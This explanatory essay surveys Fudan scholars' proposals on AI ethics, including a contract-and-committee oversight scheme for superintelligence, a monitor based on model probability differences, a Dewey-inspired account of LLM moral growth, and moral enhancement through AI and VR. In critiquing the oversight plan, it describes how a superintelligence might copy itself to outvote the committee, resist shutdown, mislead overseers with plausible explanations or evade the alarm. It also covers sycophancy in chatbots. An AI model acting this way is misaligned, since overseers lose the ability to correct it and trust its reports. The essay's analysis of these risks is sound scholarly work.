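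Her colleague Yang Qingfeng and his co-authors wrote the institute's two main reports on the subject. The first, *ASI* (2025), is subtitled *Minority Report* because most people in the debate still doubted that superintelligence was feasible. Yang's team wanted readers to treat superintelligence as an approaching problem, not science fiction. The dangers they list include systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down.

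The team disagreed about this. Liu Yongmou of Renmin University was one of the three scholars presented as the report's co-publishers. At the April 2025 forum where it came out, he called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy" and dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025). He would rather limit AI to controllable uses that serve people. He later became an adviser to the second report.

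That report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, came out in July 2026 and had twelve writers, nine expert advisers and two scientific advisers. Wang is not named in the launch notice, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI Officially Released* (2026), but her ideas may still have had some influence. In the conclusion, Yang and his co-authors describe ethics first as an object of governance, then as an instrument, and finally as a quality of governance itself. These are Wang's three levels, although the passage does not name her or indicate her view of superintelligence.

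### The "leap of being"

The second report's central claim is that superintelligence would bring a "leap of being", not merely an upgrade. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) had already rejected the common view that AI moves smoothly from narrow to general systems and then to superintelligence. He compared its development to a rock whose cracks have not yet broken through.

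Ordinary risk management identifies a danger, estimates how likely and severe it is, and sets controls. Yang and his co-authors think this approach fails once AI is an agent in its own right, because the danger then comes from the relationship between people and machines, which also changes the people. They call this "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place in shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation.

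Their main example is an American man who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father has sued Google. The case is a good reason to study relationships with AI as well as technical faults. However, it is weak evidence for a leap, because Gemini was an ordinary commercial chatbot. If such a system can already draw someone into a destructive relationship, this kind of risk predates superintelligence.

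The claim that the new risks cannot be quantified also fits poorly with the team's plan, which relies on a numerical alarm threshold and aims to catch more than 90% of ethical conflicts. To check whether it had met that target, the team would need a reliable count of the conflicts it missed.

### The intelligent contract and the human committee

The proposed remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and AI. It would set out what each side may expect, and the parties could keep revising it. It has little to do with blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out fixed terms automatically. An earlier report by Yang's team, in April 2026, described renegotiation by all parties "on an equal footing", according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026).

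In the July plan, software watches an AI system for signs of moral conflict, which Yang and his co-authors call friction. It compares the running model with a reference model and adds up the differences in how well they predict each piece of text:

F = Σ ln(q / p)

Here p is the probability that the running model gave to a piece of text, and q is the probability that the reference model gave to it. If F passes a threshold, set at 0.5 in the sample code, the system stops for a check. If the reference model gave the next word a probability of 90% and the running model gave it 50%, F rises by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, so a single word can trigger a check.

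The example shows a deeper problem with F, which measures surprise rather than morality. A harmless text in an unusual dialect might score high, while a fluent request for help cheating an elderly relative might score low because both models predict its wording well.

After the alarm, a second program looks for rules that contradict each other. In one of the team's examples, a rescuer must break down a door to save someone, but property law forbids it. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the program uses a logic with four values (true, false, both and neither) and marks the conflict "both". The AI suspends its decision, and a small language model writes an explanation for a standing committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's final ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

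This could work for a disputed loan or a hospital's policy on patient data, but not for the locked door, because the person inside may die before the committee meets. The plan therefore needs a default for emergencies.

### Could a contract bind a stronger system?

People often keep agreements because somebody can punish them if they don't. Thomas Hobbes, on whom Yang's team draws, gave that task to a sovereign, but no sovereign could punish a superintelligence stronger than all of humanity. Agreements also last while both sides gain from them. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would have reason to cooperate, but less reason as machines took over the work. Yang and his co-authors see the same flaw in alliances that states form out of necessity, since a state that becomes strong enough can leave.

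They therefore hope for a "positive" contract, whose parties live by its spirit. An AI that did so might well keep its word, but someone would first have to build an AI that values keeping its word. This is the alignment problem, which the contract was supposed to help with. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, objects that aligning a superintelligence requires the weak to defeat the strong, an objection that also applies to his contracts.

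That paper also proposes that when humans order a superintelligence to shut down, it should treat "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and obey, without arguing or copying itself. This rule is clearer than the contract, but it describes how a good system would behave without explaining how to make one. A system might even decide that people needed it and that staying on was how to treat them as ends.

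The July report also contradicts itself about who decides. The chapter on oversight gives the human committee the final ruling, but a later chapter gives a superintelligence a vote equal to any person's whenever the parties revise the contract. Yang and his co-authors argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command from a weaker party. By that reasoning, it would have no reason to obey the committee either. The two chapters might be consistent if all parties first agreed, by equal votes, to let the committee settle particular disputes. But the AI could later propose to abolish the committee, and it could win that vote if it could copy itself and each copy had a vote.

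The committee would also depend on the system's own explanations. The plan aims for members to understand and rule on more than 95% of the explanations they receive, but a clear explanation can be false. A system cleverer than its overseers could describe a conflict so as to steer them toward a particular ruling, or avoid setting off the alarm.

Yang and his co-authors admit that people might sign a contract with a superintelligence and then find every line open to reinterpretation. Commenting on Yang's 2026 book about superintelligence, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang goes further and warns that every strategy may prove ineffective, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

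The AI researcher Zeng Yi would rely less on outside rules. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he hopes that a superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This addresses motive, which the contract leaves open, but people would still need a way to tell real altruism from a good imitation. Contracts look more useful for today's weaker systems, because people can still check an AI's account against independent records and switch the AI off if the two disagree.

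## Moral growth in language models and moral enhancement of people

It is already hard to tell real altruism from a good imitation in ordinary chatbots. Wang and her co-authors address this problem in *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025). They conclude that successive versions of GPT, the models behind ChatGPT, have become much better at handling moral questions. But they think the usual way of training these models does not give them a moral character, so society needs to govern them from outside.

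That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text. People compare its answers and mark the better ones, and a second program learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the model so that this program scores its answers highly. RLHF is a common way to align a model, which means making it act in line with human values. Wang and her co-authors ask whether RLHF can ever fully align a model.

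### Dewey's impulse, habit and character

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people learn morality as they learn other things, by acting and finding out what happens. Wang and her co-authors adopt his sequence of impulse, habit and character. An impulse is a raw tendency, such as a toddler's urge to grab a toy. A habit is a learned way of acting. After enough praise and scolding, for example, a child waits for a turn without thinking about it. Character, as Dewey describes it in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), comes from habits working on one another. A child who has learned both to share and to tell the truth may then own up to breaking a friend's toy, although nobody taught the child to do that.

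*From “Customary Morality” to “Reflective Morality”*, an article about training doctors, describes Dewey's idea of moral growth as a movement from impulse and custom to reflection. Reflective people examine a situation, think about the likely consequences and choose deliberately, so they can see when a rule they normally follow would do harm.

The paper's abstract attributes the models' progress to "experience-based learning" with human feedback, but it does not match each stage to a step in training. On the natural reading, a new model is at the stage of impulse, because it will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one, and RLHF then rewards some responses until they become habits. Character would be a further stage that RLHF does not reach.

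The comparison is weakest on experience. A child who hits another child sees that child cry. During RLHF, a model's words don't affect anyone in this way, and the model gets a score based on what raters thought of them.

### The beating experiment

The evidence for moral growth comes from what Wang and her co-authors call a beating experiment, which tested GPT models at three levels: basic moral cognition, judgement in dilemmas, and moral behaviour. They report a significant improvement across the series. The abstract does not include scores, a list of the versions or a description of the beating, so readers cannot tell from the abstract how large the improvement was or whether it was equal at all three levels.

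A model can do well at one level and fail at another, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model is given a story in which an older boy is beating a younger one behind a school. Moral cognition means recognizing that this is wrong. A dilemma might be whether a bystander may injure the older boy to stop him. To test behaviour, a researcher could pose as the older boy and ask the model to write a message luring the victim back the next day. A model could condemn the beating, reason well about the bystander, and still write the message.

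An independent study supports the general trend. Tanmay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) gave models the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rank the considerations that matter most for resolving it. GPT-3 did no better than chance, while ChatGPT did better. These models are old, but they belong to the same series, and the test does not involve beatings.

Moral competence requires more than better answers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines moral performance as producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Two models might condemn the beating in answers that look the same, one because a child is being hurt and the other because texts about beatings usually condemn them, which is the mirror effect again.

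Researchers can help to separate the two by varying a single scenario. They could make the boys actors rehearsing a play, or have the older one knock the younger away from a live wire. A competent model should change its verdict in these cases, but not when only the boys' names change. Even a model that passed every version might do badly on a case about a disputed will or a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, warn that the field relies too much on matching human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. At least the behavioural level of the beating experiment goes beyond such matching.

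Testing behaviour separately was a good decision, because better moral reasoning matters little if a model still acts as before. Endo also looked beyond reasoning in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*. He trained models on 50 dilemmas paired with answers based on universal ethical principles, and reports that this reduced deception.

### Does character require self-consciousness?

Wang and her co-authors suggest that models fail to reach character "possibly" because they lack self-consciousness. Their reasoning is presumably that character involves reflecting on one's own conduct, which requires self-awareness. Someone who thinks "that was cowardly of me" must recognize the act as their own. A model can produce the same sentence, but this does not show that it recognizes anything.

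Dewey's own theory weakens the argument. *Engaging in moral learning*, a study of Dutch veterans and military chaplains, explains that he thought habits make up the self, so people who change their habits also change who they are. If the self develops out of habits, it is odd to require a finished self before habits can develop into character. A model's lack of self-consciousness might then be another sign that its development stopped early, not the reason it stopped.

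Part of what Dewey means by character can also be observed from outside. Researchers can check whether a model that is honest in conversation stays honest when a lie would help it finish a task, without knowing whether it is conscious. The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff says in Scientific American that chatbots give reasonable answers to ethical problems despite shortcomings such as a lack of self-consciousness. However, reasonable answers do not amount to character, so his point does not refute Wang and her co-authors.

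The shortfall has simpler explanations. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), RLHF rewards answers that mention human rights and universal principles whether or not the model has absorbed those principles. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* says that training models to match users' beliefs has led to sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. A person who always said what the listener approved of would have a strong habit but not much character. A standard chatbot also isn't trained while it talks to users, so it cannot learn from the results of its advice as Dewey's child would.

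The choice of explanation matters because developers could address these causes without building a conscious machine. They could reward different things, or train models on the consequences of their actions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites An and Du (2025), who trained a model directly on structured moral reasoning and found that it improved on cases unlike those in its training. The limits of RLHF need not apply to other alignment methods.

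The call for regulation does not depend on any of this. Governments license surgeons and pilots, who are self-conscious and often have excellent characters, because their mistakes can kill people and because patients and passengers cannot judge their competence. The same reasons would apply to a model that had reached Dewey's third stage. A pocket calculator has no character and needs hardly any regulation. The possible harm and how easily outsiders can check the system are much better grounds for regulation than its moral development. Research on moral growth can still help regulators choose their tests, which should examine both what a model does and how it reasons.

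### A rival account based on Kohlberg

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*, are more hopeful about what training can achieve. They build on the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who classified people by the reasons they give for a moral choice, not by the choice itself. They want models to have "endogenous" morality, meaning that a model internalizes human ethical norms and acts on them. They propose two kinds of training for each of Kohlberg's levels of moral development.

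| Kohlberg's level | A typical reason not to steal | Proposed training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | Thieves get punished | Set absolute limits with fixed rules and penalties, then train the model to balance several values |
| Conventional | The law forbids it and people would disapprove | Teach the model to read social situations, then have it learn altruism in games with other models |
| Post-conventional | It wrongs the owner, whatever the law says | Teach the model to apply moral lessons to new cases, then to work out universal principles |

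Zhang and colleagues rate current models lower than Wang and her co-authors do, describing a high level of moral cognition but poor and unstable moral judgement. But they expect better engineering to bring models to the highest level, whereas Wang and her co-authors look to law and outside governance.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet carried out their plan, and they say its feasibility still needs to be validated. Some of the technical choices look arbitrary. For the fifth kind of training, they propose two methods that engineers mostly know as ways to generate images and other data, and it is unclear why these would help a model transfer moral lessons. Their goals may also conflict. They want AI to be controllable and also to develop autonomously, but a model that worked out its own principles might decide that one of its fixed limits was wrong.

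Kohlberg's levels have the advantage that researchers can score models on them. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models playing the role of teachers, found that models built for reasoning scored higher than others. Switching on the reasoning mode of one Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, raised its score from 2.68 to 2.81. But many models, especially Chinese ones, did substantially better in Chinese than in English, which makes the scores suspect, since a person does not become more morally mature by changing languages. High scores are also suspect because RLHF rewards talk of universal principles. Dewey's emphasis on conduct avoids that problem, although it has no ready-made scale.

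### Three roles for AI in a moral decision

In December 2025 Wang gave a lecture that AI-HSS advertised as "Feasible Pathways for Moral Enhancement in AI". She mostly discussed using technology to make people more moral, although the title suggests a talk about making AI more moral. According to PhilPapers' *Moral enhancement*, supporters of this idea believe that evolution left humans with limits that prevent them from solving today's moral crises, and that technology could overcome those limits.

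Wang compared three routes to moral enhancement, according to AI-HSS. Biotechnology, such as gene editing or nanomedicine, might improve someone's moral character but could infringe free will. Virtual reality offers immersive experiences, but it risks mind control and its effects may not transfer to real life. The third route is AI, which could decide for people, advise them, or guide them through Socratic questioning.

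For example, a woman's 82-year-old father has scraped two parked cars this year. He needs the car to see his friends, and he has asked her not to tell his doctor. An AI that decides for her might e-mail the doctor. That could be the right result, but she would not have made the decision, and she might struggle to explain it to her father.

An AI adviser might recommend that she talk to her father first and contact the doctor if he refuses a driving test. She would still choose, but if she cannot find out why the AI puts safety above loyalty, she cannot judge the advice well. A Socratic AI would instead have her work out the answer herself by asking what her father would lose without the car, or whether she would want her own children to keep such a secret.

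Wang worries that AI may take decisions away from people and that its algorithms are opaque. The first worry applies most clearly to the AI that sends the e-mail, and the second to the adviser. She insists that AI should help people decide better and that people must keep the final decision. The Socratic role fits these requirements best. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends a similar assistant, arguing that other proposals, both biomedical and AI-based, disregard personal autonomy.

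But questions can steer people too. If the AI asks the woman only about children her father might run over, she will probably call the doctor. The influence might also outlast the conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether a model's effect on people's moral views can last for weeks and change their real decisions.

A person can also keep the final decision in name only. The woman could press "send" on a letter the AI had drafted, without thinking any harder than if it had acted alone. She needs time, reasons and a real chance to refuse. In the discussion after the lecture, Wang said that value-sensitive design should resolve ethical conflicts in AI's decisions, and called for regulation of algorithms and for companies to meet their ethical responsibilities. Careful design could make sure the AI raises both the father's independence and other people's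 safety, but it could not settle which matters more.

Biotechnology may deserve more consideration than Wang Guoyu's objection suggests. In *Moral Bioenhancement and Virtue Ethics*, Wang Yijie (2025), also at Fudan, questions the sharp line that critics draw between natural and artificial ways of becoming a better person. A drug that helped someone keep a promise might support that person's will instead of overriding it. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* considers the separate objection that such help makes moral improvement less of an achievement, and accepts that this could plausibly be true in some cases.

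### Virtual reality and moral learning

Wang has co-written two papers on VR, both published in 2026 with Jinglin Zhou as first author. The more ambitious one, *Virtual reality and agential moral enhancement*, written with Y. Liu, is a philosophical argument, not an experiment. The CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future lists it among Wang's selected articles. Other philosophers had proposed using VR to let people see through someone else's eyes and so feel more empathy. Zhou, Liu and Wang reply that empathy may fade, and that it gives little guidance when interests conflict or the facts are uncertain. The woman in the example, for instance, might feel for both her father and the people he could injure.

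Zhou, Liu and Wang return to Dewey, who thought that people grow by facing problematic situations. VR could simulate such situations so that users refine their beliefs, practise deliberating and develop character. They propose two designs and want professionals to supervise the sessions. Wang thus applies Dewey's idea to both machines and people, and the comparison supports her view of RLHF, because a VR user has to act in a difficult situation and deal with the result, while a chatbot under RLHF mainly learns which answers people prefer.

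In the other paper, *Enhancing the Teaching of Applied Ethics with Virtual-Reality-Presented Thought Experiments*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested VR in a classroom as a way to help students who found philosophers' imaginary cases dull or hard to picture. In spring 2024 they taught 43 undergraduates about the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it towards one. Thirty-six of the students gave valid answers to a questionnaire about the written cases and tried the VR version two weeks later.

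Each student first drove a trolley with failed brakes and had 20 seconds to choose a track. In a second scene, the student was a passer-by who found a button that could divert the trolley. The team switched the view to a beach at the moment of impact to avoid distressing the students. The students then filled in two more questionnaires, and 13 of them gave interviews a week later.

Afterwards, 86% of students said that VR had made the abstract descriptions concrete. The share who found the thought experiments interesting rose from 63.9% to 80.6%, an increase of six students. The share willing to try more of them rose from 77.8% to 80.6%, an increase of one student. Some students felt the situation more keenly, while others treated it as a game, and 78% said unrealistic scenes might make them less serious.

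These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the study had no comparison group, so the novelty of the headsets may explain much of the extra interest. Four of the 13 interviewees also said they had chosen what they thought the philosophers expected. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using VR before students do the reading.

VR serves different purposes in the two papers. In the classroom, the 20-second limit was useful because it left students little time to apply a theory and so brought out their first intuitions. Moral enhancement, as Zhou, Liu and Wang describe it, requires deliberation, and 20 seconds is hardly enough for that. The classroom study also measured interest and imagination, not whether anyone became a better person.

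It is also not obvious which behaviour in VR would count as better. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of earlier experiments, describes a gap between what people say and what they do. Participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several on a virtual footbridge than to approve of it in writing. To find out whether VR improves people, researchers would have to study them outside the headset, for instance by checking months later whether they keep more of their promises.
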